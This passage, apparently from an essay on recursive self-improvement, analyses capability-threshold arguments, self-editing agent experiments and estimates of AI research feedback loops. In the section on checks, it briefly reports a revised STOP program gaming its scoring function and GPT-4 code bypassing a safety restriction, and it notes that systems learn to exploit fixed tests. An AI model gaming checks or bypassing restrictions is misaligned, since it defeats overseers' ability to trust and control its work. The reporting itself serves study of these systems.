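2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would then follow.

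Step 3 matters only if "better" means better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, which requires the further premise that people designed the machine. If it is a better designer than the people who made it, it should be able to improve on their best design. This is a good argument if one clever person designed the machine. But hundreds of people design a frontier model, using experiments on large clusters of chips, and Good's definition compares the machine with any single person, not with a company. Copies of the machine could match the number of people, but they wouldn't supply the chips needed for the experiments.

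Step 4 also requires that progress not become harder faster than the designers improve, and that someone use the machine for design. An earlier version of the argument, in Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), included the second premise, saying that once a machine is "good enough", it "can be put to work designing an even better machine". Even a machine with enough ability has to be put to work, and that depends on how the system is set up.

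Even with all these premises, Good's argument would establish only a level at which an explosion happens. It would not rule out one at a lower level. Yampolskiy also leaves this open. He guesses that the minimum intelligence for recursive self-improvement is about human level, but he doesn't exclude a system below that.

### How clever, and how many

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, looked for the minimum level of capability at which a program can improve itself without end. The best reason to expect such a minimum comes from animals. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, however long they work at it. Neanderthals had bigger brains than modern humans, yet according to Hall their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years. More time didn't help them, so more speed might not help a machine below the minimum. Hall wondered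 whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 would improve itself exponentially.

Hall thought that both ability and organisation mattered. He based his belief that unlimited learning is possible on science as a whole, because individual scientists die, forget and get stuck in their ways, while others correct them. He concluded that AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community. The Neanderthal evidence may not separate ability from organisation either, since the people who replaced the Neanderthals could have differed in how they shared ideas as well as in how they thought.

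AI has advanced furthest in writing code, contrary to Hall's prediction that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. A model can be better than most researchers at programming and worse than most at choosing experiments, so anyone who proposes a single threshold has to specify which ability it applies to.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made Good's argument more precise. He used AI+ for an AI more intelligent than humans, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. To get from the first to the second, he relied on a *proportionality thesis*, quoted in Cunningham's catalogue, which says that when a system becomes more intelligent, its ability to design intelligent systems always increases in the same proportion. For example, if every machine can design one 10% more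 intelligent than itself, then after 49 rounds the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first.

This supports an explosion but gives little support to a threshold. The thesis implies that a 1% rise in intelligence adds 1% to design capacity at every level, so a weak machine gains in the same proportion as a strong one. Human level matters only because people are better designers than machines below that level, and a laboratory would presumably keep using them. When it switches to machines depends on their cost and number as well as their intelligence. Birch might switch to a weaker designer if it could run ten thousand copies for the price of one engineer.

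Chalmers thought rejecting the proportionality thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. He also worried that the qualities people want to amplify in an AI may have little to do with its ability to design better software. Yampolskiy calls this the correlation obstacle. For example, Alder's models could become much better at law and medicine without becoming more useful to Alder's engineers.

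### Why the last few tasks might matter most

Full automation of AI research is a better candidate for a threshold. In their Forethought paper on ASARA, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call systems capable of it "a critical threshold in AI development," in a passage Cunningham quotes. The weak-links assumption, that the scarcest tasks limit total output, is a reason to agree.

Suppose AI does some of a laboratory's research tasks and people do the rest, with each group spreading its effort evenly over its own tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, extra work on one task is a poor replacement for work on another. The table shows how much 1% more AI labour then adds to research output.

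| Share of tasks AI does | 1 AI worker per person | 100 per person | 10,000 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 0.99% | 0.45% | 0.008% |
| 99% | 1.00% | 0.99% | 0.49% |
| 100% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

With 10,000 AI workers per person, extra AI labour is almost useless when AI does 90% of the tasks, because it speeds up only the steps that were already fast. Nearly all of the benefit comes from automating the last tenth. If frontier hardening is 0.5, each 1% improvement in the AI counts as 1% more AI labour, and no gain is lost, the loop becomes self-amplifying when AI does about 99% of the tasks. A laboratory could therefore automate steadily for years with little effect, then see a sudden change when few tasks are left to automate.

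This is a real threshold, but its position varies with the number of AI workers per person. It falls to 91% with 100 AI workers per person and to 50% with one. The share of tasks that AI does also depends on more than the model's ability. With the same model, the share rises if Birch stops requiring a person to approve every small experiment, and it falls if a new law requires a human signature.

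"Full automation" can also refer to several different points. Cotra proposes two milestones after adequacy, the point at which AIs can just barely keep a field going alone. A field reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing all the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would speed it up. Supremacy depends heavily on what the people are doing, so a laboratory whose staff mostly delay decisions would reach it with a weaker AI than one whose staff have good ideas.

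### A program that contains its own description

Zhang and colleagues propose a threshold based on self-knowledge. In their view, a system can sustain its own improvement only if it can simulate how it works and use the result to modify itself. They call this ability introspection, and they use a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 to build a system that has it.

Take any mechanical procedure F that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always finishes. According to Kleene's theorem, some program e behaves exactly like its own transformed version:

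e ≃ F(e)

The sign ≃ means that the two programs give the same output for every input. Let F turn any text into a program that prints that text. The theorem guarantees a program e that behaves like a program that prints e, so e prints its own text.

That looks impossible at first, because a program that quoted itself in full would have to be longer than itself. The solution is to store a description once and use it twice. An instruction in English can do the same:

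Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes it out again in full. The words in quotation marks work like von Neumann's tape, which component A reads and component B copies.

F could instead turn the text of one program into a second program that simulates the first for a limited number of steps. The theorem then guarantees a program that simulates itself. (Without the limit, F might never finish, and the theorem wouldn't apply.) Zhang and colleagues add an evaluator, which scores the simulated run, and a modifier, which rewrites the text in response. The resulting program simulates itself, scores the run and writes a successor that can do the same.

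Zhang and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can eventually turn into any other program, even one with a different evaluator. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that works through all possible texts in order, so it shows only that an exhaustive search eventually reaches every program. They also prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether it is an improvement. They accept that their results do not guarantee better performance.

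### Ability or architecture

Zhang and colleagues' formal results concern architecture, although they first describe their threshold as a "critical level of self-modeling capacity", which sounds like ability. A system that can make any chosen change to itself must have a working body, a stored description of that whole body, and an interpreter that can read the description. A one-line program that prints itself contains a complete self-description, though it has no intelligence. A frontier model without access to its own weights would lack such a description, even if it could pass any examination.

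Capability matters again when Zhang and colleagues discuss real language models, whose knowledge of themselves is partial and varies in quality. In one experiment they review, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. A different study, of 21 models, found no sign of such privileged access. Zhang and colleagues call what current models have "quasi-introspection", and they leave open whether a better self-model would make improvement take off suddenly or gradually.

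Zhang and colleagues' proof that the architecture is necessary assumes that the system receives no outside supply of its own code and works out each change itself. The first assumption doesn't hold at Birch, where staff keep the weights, training code and experimental records and can give them to the model. Zhang and colleagues still place a system with this sort of help below the threshold, because it isn't autonomous. But if the question is whether progress at Birch will amplify, it doesn't matter much whether the model stores its own description or reads it from the company's files.

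Biological evolution does not meet the second condition, because mutations are undirected. Zhang and colleagues place undirected change in von Neumann's degenerative regime. This is hard to reconcile with their account of his machine, in which random changes to the tape can produce useful abilities that later generations inherit. Organisms became more complex for billions of years before any of them could model itself. A system may well need introspection to improve itself deliberately and alone, but improvement can continue without it.

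A system might also cross such a threshold and later fall back below it. Yampolskiy points out that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and that the difficulty of understanding oneself may grow faster than intelligence does, so an AI that began with a full understanding of itself could lose it by improving. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

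### Three readings of the structural thesis

None of these arguments identifies a capability level that is enough by itself to start recursive self-improvement. Burtsev's claim that the onset depends on system structure is a separate matter, and whether it is right depends on what it means.

The weakest version of the structural claim is that a loop exists because of how its parts connect. This is true but fairly trivial. It explains why the original Alder had no research loop, regardless of its model's test scores.

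A more substantial reading of the question concerns the loop's strength, which depends on both structure and capability. In the reproduction number, χa/σ, the potential gain from better AI (a) is multiplied by the share of that gain that gets through (χ). Because the two are multiplied, the result can't be divided into a part due to each, just as a field's area can't be divided into a part due to its length and a part due to its width. One can still ask how the result would change if one factor changed and the other stayed fixed.

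The remaining reading is that recursive self-improvement does not begin at the same capability level in every case. This reading is closest to Burtsev's own wording, and it is the one that matters most to anyone who wants to use test scores as a warning.

### The same capability with different outcomes

Burtsev's main example shows what both sides have right. Capability, x, runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current approach to AI. Hardening is 2/(1 − x), as in the earlier example of a finite frontier. Closure is

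χ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10x))

which starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 as the AI improves. The reproduction number is therefore

R(x) = a · χ(x) · (1 − x) / 2

At x = 0 this is simply a/4. Burtsev tries four values of the gain.

| Gain a | R at x = 0 | Highest R | Where R is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.18 | Nowhere |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | From about x = 0.11 to x = 0.30 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | From the start to about x = 0.67 |
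| 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | From the start to about x = 0.87 |

The second column supports the view that recursive self-improvement depends on structure. All four systems have the same capability, but two amplify small improvements and two don't, so no one could distinguish the two kinds by knowing x.

The row for a gain of 3 supports the capability view. At the start, R is 0.75 and small head starts fade. As the AI gets better, more of its work survives, and by x = 0.11 closure has risen to 0.75 and R to 1, with no change to the laboratory's organisation or the gain. In this laboratory, then, amplification begins at a particular capability level.

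That level exists only because Burtsev assumes that closure rises with capability. If closure stayed at 0.5, R would start at 0.75 and then only fall. The assumption is reasonable, since better code should pass review more often, but Burtsev chose the curve and its steepness for illustration. The laboratory could also reach the threshold with its current model. At x = 0, an R of 1 requires a closure of two thirds, which faster or more reliable testing might achieve.

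A small change in the gain also greatly changes the capability level at which amplification starts. If the gain is below about 2.8, amplification never starts at any capability level, and if the gain is above 4, it is under way from the beginning. Between those values, it starts later, but always below x = 0.2. In the example with a gain of 3, amplification is over by x = 0.30, well before the point at which Burtsev places AGI, so someone who used the arrival of AGI as the warning sign would miss it entirely.

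The less capable of two AIs can be the one in a self-amplifying loop. A gain of 6 gives an R of 1.5 at x = 0, while a gain of 15 gives an R of only 0.75 at x = 0.9.

### Whether gain is an ability of the model

A defender of the capability view can object that the comparison at x = 0 supports the structural view only if gain is structural, and gain seems to be partly an ability of the model. Capability, as Burtsev defines it, is an average over many research tasks. Two models could have the same average even if one is very good at writing code and the other is very good at choosing experiments. If the laboratory lacks good experiments, improving the second model by 1% might raise research productivity far more than improving the first by 1%. The models would then have the same x but different gains because they are good at different things. Calling that difference structural because gain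 appears in an equation about a loop would settle the question by definition, as would defining capability as whatever raises research productivity.

The objection is strong because Burtsev defines gain as the effect that better AI would have if nothing constrained its use. That definition moves the laboratory's bottlenecks out of a and into χ. What remains in a depends mostly on the model and on how much AI research benefits from better AI. The four values at x = 0 therefore show mainly that a single score leaves out something important, but they don't show that the missing part is the system's structure.

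Closure gives the structural side a better reply. Suppose Alder and Birch use identical copies of a model for research, at x = 0 and with a gain of 3. Birch tests the model's proposals automatically, and 80% of the potential gain reaches its next model. Alder sends every proposal to a small group of reviewers, and only 40% of the potential gain reaches its next model. Birch's R is 1.2 and Alder's is 0.6. Both copies would score the same on any test, so capability can't explain why only Birch's loop amplifies. Burtsev makes the same point by calling closure a property of the development process, "not simply of model autonomy".

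This reply refutes the claim that capability alone determines when recursive self-improvement begins. Whether the loop closes still depends partly on the model, because a more careful model would get more of its work past Alder's reviewers. A very capable one might even repair the process, for example by writing the automatic tests that Alder lacks, in which case the system's structure would depend on the model's capability. That seems plausible where the bottleneck is software, but less so where it is a shortage of chips or a rule about who must approve a training run. Even where such a repair is possible, Alder would need a model good enough to make it, while Birch would already have a self-amplifying loop without a model that good.

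The leading companies may use similar chips, methods and tools, and lose similar shares of what their models produce. If so, amplification might begin at nearly the same capability in all of them. A test score could then be a useful warning even though it measures only part of the cause. To check this, researchers would need to vary the model and the loop separately.

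## Experiments that change the loop or the model

In experiments on small programs that rewrite their own code, researchers can change the model or the review process and keep nearly everything else the same. A run takes days or weeks, so they can repeat it with each change, which nobody can do with a year of work at a frontier laboratory.

### One loop, three models

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran the same loop with three language models. The loop is built around an improver, a program that takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is also code, so it can work on itself. In symbols,

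I_t = I_(t−1)(û, I_(t−1), L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, which never changes, and û is an improver's average result on a set of tasks.

The main task was to find a hidden rule. Each example was a string of ten zeros and ones, and its label depended on whether certain positions contained an odd number of ones. Some of the labels were wrong, and the program had to predict the labels of new strings.

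The average score rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more.

This supports the capability view, since only the model differed. But the models' scores before self-improvement would have predicted the opposite result. With the original improver, GPT-3.5 scored 65% and GPT-4 scored 61%, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more complex programs that ran out of time. GPT-3.5 was worse at editing the improver without breaking it. Some of its ideas, such as replacing bits of text at random, did little damage to a short solution but ruined the longer improver.

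The loop also suited GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues chose the starting improver partly because it drew the most novel proposals from that model. The loop kept only one improver at a time, so a bad revision could spoil every later round. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that better supporting code and a larger budget might make up for some of the limits of weaker models.

GPT-4's improver did become better at improving. After four rounds on the hidden-rule task, one improver beat the original on five tasks it had never worked on. It scored 75% on a set of logic problems, compared with 21% for the original, but only 22.1% compared with 20.6% on a problem about where to place facilities. This comes close to a swap test because both improvers used the same model, but the researchers had chosen one of the better improvers for the comparison.

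### One model, several loops

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept the model fixed and changed the loop. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change will help. The Darwin version replaces the proof with a coding test.

It starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of all working versions. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A separate model reads the record of a task the agent failed and proposes one general improvement. The agent then makes the change to its own code, and the new version takes the test. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score has dropped.

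After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. The weights of the underlying models stayed the same. The researchers then repeated the experiment with parts of the loop removed.

| Version of the loop | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
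|---|---|---|
| Full version | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |

In the second version, improved agents never modify anything, so the improver stays fixed. That version still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, so most of the progress needed no recursion in Han and colleagues' strict sense. Letting improved agents make the changes added the other 11 points.

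The archive mattered more. Without it, almost all of the gain disappeared, because each agent had to build on the previous one, however bad it was. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents, and a loop that kept only the best agent would have discarded both. This also casts some doubt on the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, because STOP had no archive, and a weaker model that often breaks its own improver has the most to gain from being able to return to an earlier version.

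The Polyglot scores come from only 50 tasks, so the difference between 38% and 28% is five tasks. Scores from three runs of the full loop on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests the difference is more than noise.

### Good agents with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on an assumption close to the capability view, that an agent with a higher coding score will be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by measuring the correlation between the scores two earlier methods used to select agents and the best result each agent's descendants achieved. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44. Squaring them shows that an agent's own score accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its descendants' best results.

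The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because an agent that the search picks often has more descendants, and so more chances that one of them scores high, regardless of the agent's own quality. Even so, two agents with the same model and similar scores can have descendants that score very differently.

The Huxley version therefore judges an agent by the combined test results of the agent and its descendants. Suppose each agent takes 60 tests. Agent A passes 30, while its two children pass 20 and 16. Agent B passes only 24, but its two children pass 30 and 33. A and its children pass 66 of 180 tests (37%), while B and its children pass 87 (48%), so the search would usually build on B.

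*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. The Huxley version shows the agent one failed attempt. The Mendel version can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at a task alongside another agent's. These comparisons help distinguish a general weakness from a chance failure.

The table combines the results of the two studies. The agents in each row had the same models, starting agent and number of test attempts.

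| Benchmark | Models | Test attempts | Start | Darwin | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 800 | 40.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% | – |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 200 | 68.3% | – | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | Qwen3-Coder, two sizes | 800 | 20.3% | 27.1% | 30.5% | – |
| Polyglot | Qwen3.6 | 200 | 50.8% | – | 77.9% | 93.2% |

Along each row, only the loop changes. The Huxley version beat the Darwin version by about 3 points, which on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60. It also used less processor time on that benchmark, 517 hours instead of 1,231. The Mendel version's 15-point lead on Polyglot is harder to attribute to chance. But when Liu, Liu and colleagues removed the comparison between agents, the score fell to 74.6%, below that of the simpler Huxley version. If a loop with an extra source of evidence can do worse than one without it, differences of a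 few points probably mean little. The researchers acknowledge that cost limited the number of runs.

The Huxley column gives a rough comparison of one loop with different models. On Polyglot, the loop gained 27 points with Qwen3.6 and 10 with the Qwen3-Coder models, even though the Qwen3.6 run had a quarter as many test attempts. On SWE-bench, it gained 5 points with Qwen3.6 and 17 with the GPT-5 models. Changing the model thus seems to matter at least as much as changing the loop, but the starting scores and budgets also differ, and Qwen3.6 had less room to improve on SWE-bench.

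### Making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what an agent should improve next, and the agent can't change it. The agent gets better at improving itself only because the test and the self-editing are both coding tasks. An agent that got better at writing poetry wouldn't be expected to get better at editing its own program.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that does the tasks and the part that makes the changes in a single program, and the agent may edit all of it. In Han and colleagues' notation, φ can now change. The system gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot. It did significantly better than earlier methods at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where coding skill and task skill differ more.

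To test whether the improver itself had improved, the researchers took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and used them to create agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved agents were still effective at creating new ones, and nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred improver rather than from the part that had learned the old tasks. Among other things, the improvers had added a lasting memory and a way to track which changes had worked.

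This is better evidence of recursive self-improvement in the strict sense than a rising benchmark score is. It doesn't show that the improvement accelerates, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say so explicitly.

### The same agent with a new model

Most of these studies also put a different model into the finished agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's simple starting agent scored about the same on SWE-bench with three models: 20% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 23% with o3-mini and 19% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The evolved agent scored 50%, 33% and 59.5% with the same models.

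The same change of structure therefore raised one model's score by 10 points and another's by 40. Tests using only the simple agent would have made the two models look equally capable. This complicates the idea of a capability threshold, because a model's score depends on the program around it, and there is no neutral program in which to measure it.

The benefit can also be very small. The agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised the score of either Claude model by little more than a point. In contrast, the agent that the Mendel version evolved on SWE-bench with Qwen3.6 gained more with a new model than with the original. It gained 10 points with Qwen3.6 and 30 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not used in its evolution.

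All these swaps took place after the search had ended, so the new models solved tasks with the finished agent but never edited it. The results show that a good design often works with other models. They do not show whether the loop would have found a better design if it had used a different model from the start.

### Loops that feed on their own output

A loop that retrains the model can make it worse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, which Chen, Wang and Qu summarise, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare cases in the original data and degenerate, an effect called *model collapse*.

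Rare cases disappear first because of sampling. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of ordinary text, and a model learns from a thousand words. There is a 37% chance that the word isn't among them. If the model then never uses the word, a successor that learns only from the model's text can't learn it either.

Collapse depends on whether the synthetic data replaces the real data or is added to it. The simplest linear case is a model that learns one number, such as the average height of a population. The first version averages 100 real measurements, and its expected squared error is v. It then generates 100 artificial heights around its estimate, with the same spread as the real ones.

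If the second version learns only from the artificial heights, it inherits the first version's error and adds a new one of the same size. Writing m_n for the estimate of version n and e_n for the new sampling error,

m_n = m_(n−1) + e_n

The errors are independent, so the expected squared error after n versions is nv. It grows without limit.

Now suppose that each version learns from all the data so far, including the real measurements. The first n − 1 batches have an average of m_(n−1), and the newest has an average of m_(n−1) + e_n. The newest batch is only one of n, so

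m_n = m_(n−1) + e_n/n

The expected squared error is v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds vπ²/6, or about 1.64v.

| Version | Error if new data replace old | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00v | 1.00v |
| 2 | 2.00v | 1.25v |
| 5 | 5.00v | 1.46v |
| 10 | 10.00v | 1.55v |
| 100 | 100.00v | 1.63v |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that the same holds for linear regression in general, where adding synthetic data to the real data prevents collapse by keeping the error bounded. But the error never falls below that of the first version, because the artificial heights contain no new information about the population.

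It also requires ever more data, since version 100 learns from 100 batches. If each version instead learns from one batch, with a share p of fresh real data and the rest from the previous version, the error settles at v/(1 − (1−p)²). That is about 5v with 10% real data and about 50v with 1%. Chen, Wang and Qu report that nobody has worked out how little outside data would be enough for practical systems.

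Later work disagrees partly because "collapse" has several meanings. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can cause collapse, in the sense that more training data stops helping. The height example shows a similar effect. If 1% of the data always comes from a model whose estimate is 10 centimetres too high, the new average will be a millimetre too high, and this error will neither grow nor shrink as the dataset gets larger.

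Chen, Wang and Qu also describe a result by Hector Zenil that a system degenerates if the share of outside information in its training shrinks towards zero. This can't hold without further conditions, because in the accumulating case the error stays bounded even though the real measurements are only 1% of the data by version 100 and their share keeps shrinking.

### What the check adds

To do better than its original data, a loop needs a way to separate good output from bad. Suppose Birch's model solves 30% of coding problems correctly and trains on its own solutions. Without a check, 30% of the training examples are correct, and a perfect check raises that to 100%. If another model acts as judge and accepts 90% of correct solutions but also 30% of wrong ones, 56% of the accepted examples are correct. A judge that accepts wrong and right answers at the same rate leaves the figure at 30%,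 however many answers it rejects.

Chen, Wang and Qu rank checks from strongest to weakest.

| Check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks mathematical proofs | Covers few kinds of task |
| Running the result | Software tests, benchmarks | Wrong code can pass, and systems learn to exploit a fixed test |
| Learned judge | A model that grades answers | Limited by the judge's own ability |
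| Self-assessment | A model's confidence in its answer | Rewards confident mistakes |

The survey of 1,250 papers finds that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the check is stronger. It describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The pattern could be partly due to current models being good at mathematics and coding, which also have the best checks.

Experiments that add or remove a check within one kind of task avoid that problem. In Mirror Loop, an experiment the survey describes, models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own answers for ten rounds. A measure of how much each revision changed the information in the answer fell by 55%, so the models were increasingly just rephrasing. A single outside check in the third round restarted progress. The models' weights hadn't changed, so this is another case where changing the loop changed the outcome.

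Without such help, improvement tends to stop early. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that Self-Refine, in which a model revises its own drafts, levels off after a few rounds. A study of literary translation with nine models found that revision mostly improved style and fluency, and improved accuracy less. More computing power helps. In one comparison of 34 set-ups, the best gained 7.1 points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning but needed about 20 times as much computation.

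Notes that agents write for their own later use can have the same problem. On the SkillsBench benchmark, instructions written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 points, while instructions written by models made no measurable difference. Researchers are now trying to close that gap by testing the model-written instructions and revising them based on the results.

Training can fail even with a strong check. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a study in which a model trained on coding problems with automatic tests as its reward. Its success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although the reward was sound. The training process itself caused the collapse, and the ranking of checks doesn't cover that process.

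A check that works for one system can also fail for a better one. While developing STOP, Zelikman and colleagues used a scoring function that assumed a certain answer format. One revised program returned answers in a different format, and the function calculated an accuracy of over 1,000%. In a separate test with 10,000 attempts per model, GPT-4, the more capable model, wrote code that bypassed a safety restriction in 0.42% of attempts, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5. A laboratory that upgrades its model may therefore have to upgrade its checks to keep the loop as reliable as before.

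### What a frozen model leaves out

The self-editing agents all run on models with fixed weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left out retraining because of the computing power it would need. Even without it, a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) derives a limit from this. If the models and other resources stay fixed, one unchanging program with access to them could simulate the whole process, including the growing archive and every edit to the improver. Self-modification therefore can't make a problem solvable if those resources could never have solved it, even in principle. The limit is loose, since the entire rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench took place within it. It applies to what a system could compute given unlimited time, so it is little help in predicting what the system will find in two weeks.

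The frozen model is a bigger obstacle to generalizing to laboratories. In these experiments, a new version only has to pass a coding test, which takes little time or money. At Birch, an improvement may need months of experiments, training and review before it helps with further research. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about operational closure or feedback delay at a real company.

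These experiments also cannot provide a reproduction number. Benchmark scores stop at 100%, so once an agent reaches 93%, its score will rise more slowly even if the improver is still getting better.

A more informative experiment would run a weaker and a stronger model in each of two loops, one with good checks and an archive and one without. In each loop, the model would train its successor and hand over the work to it, for several generations. If the weaker model kept improving in the good loop while the stronger one stalled in the poor loop, that would directly support the structural view. If both loops worked with the stronger model and neither worked with the weaker one, that would favour a capability threshold. Small models would make the experiment affordable, but the result might not carry over to large ones, since performance moved in opposite directions with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in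 the same loop.

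## Measuring the loop in AI research today

Estimating a real company's reproduction number requires figures on researchers, chips, spending and models, few of which are public. Cunningham and colleagues made an estimate from the data available in September 2026. They concluded that the feedback was probably still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but was getting stronger.

### Three numbers and a threshold

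Cunningham and colleagues regroup their condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product:

k × h × m > 1

Here k is the *return to research*, the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. Effort includes researchers, chips for experiments and AI workers. The quantity h is how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and m is how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms. Together, k, h and m give the reproduction number of a loop without delay.

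They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among past models, each doubling of training compute added about 4.5 points. If doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, it also adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to an m of 6.5 in the formula's units.

They estimate k by comparing the growth of training efficiency with the growth of research effort. One study found that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability fell to a third each year, so efficiency tripled annually. Research effort also roughly tripled each year, since staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold and the supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. Because the two rates are about equal, they put k at 1.

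The loop then meets the condition if the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency are enough to double research productivity. That is about 15% per point when calculated with logarithms, or about 17% with compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate how much each point raises productivity, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not yet clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2026 reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which makes the product k × h × m about 0.6. To reach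 the threshold, the same 16 points would have needed to raise productivity about twelvefold.

### How firm the estimate is

The weakest input is h, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence". Studies of how much AI helps people rarely report how much more capable the AI had become. Cunningham and colleagues' own figure combines a survey about one model, Mythos Preview, with the score of another, Opus 4.8, and they think the fourfold gain is very likely too high.

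The survey also covers only people's work, whereas research effort includes chips. One estimate of the cost of training models suggests that staff account for a third of research costs. If so, and if each input counts in proportion to its cost, a fourfold gain for staff raises total effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

Other inputs could be wrong in the opposite direction. The threefold figure for algorithmic progress covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but the ECI also reflects later training. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that progress across all stages is tenfold a year. If that is right and effort still tripled, k is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. The table changes one input at a time.

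| Change to the calculation | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.6 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% | 0.5 |
| Research effort grows tenfold a year | 32% | 9% | 0.3 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | 0.3 |
| Staff are a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.2 |

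Tenfold growth in effort may be realistic. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The main calculation leaves this growth out. Only faster algorithmic progress raises the product above 1, and combining it with a twofold gain for staff brings the product back down to 0.6. The return to research is also very uncertain. Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 would put the threshold anywhere between 4% and 38%.

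The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average of 9% is therefore compatible with a loop that has recently become self-amplifying.

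We can estimate h without asking staff. If a company spends its research budget where it does the most good, h equals the share spent on running AI workers multiplied by the percentage increase in AI workers that one ECI point is worth. Older estimates suggest that this increase is roughly 15% to 30%. Even at 30%, h would reach 15% only if the company spent about half its research budget on running AI workers.

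No company publishes that share. OpenAI has disclosed that by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI output a day, at the prices customers pay, and that one in ten used more than $7,000. Calculating a share of the budget from those figures would also require knowing what OpenAI spends on salaries and experiments.

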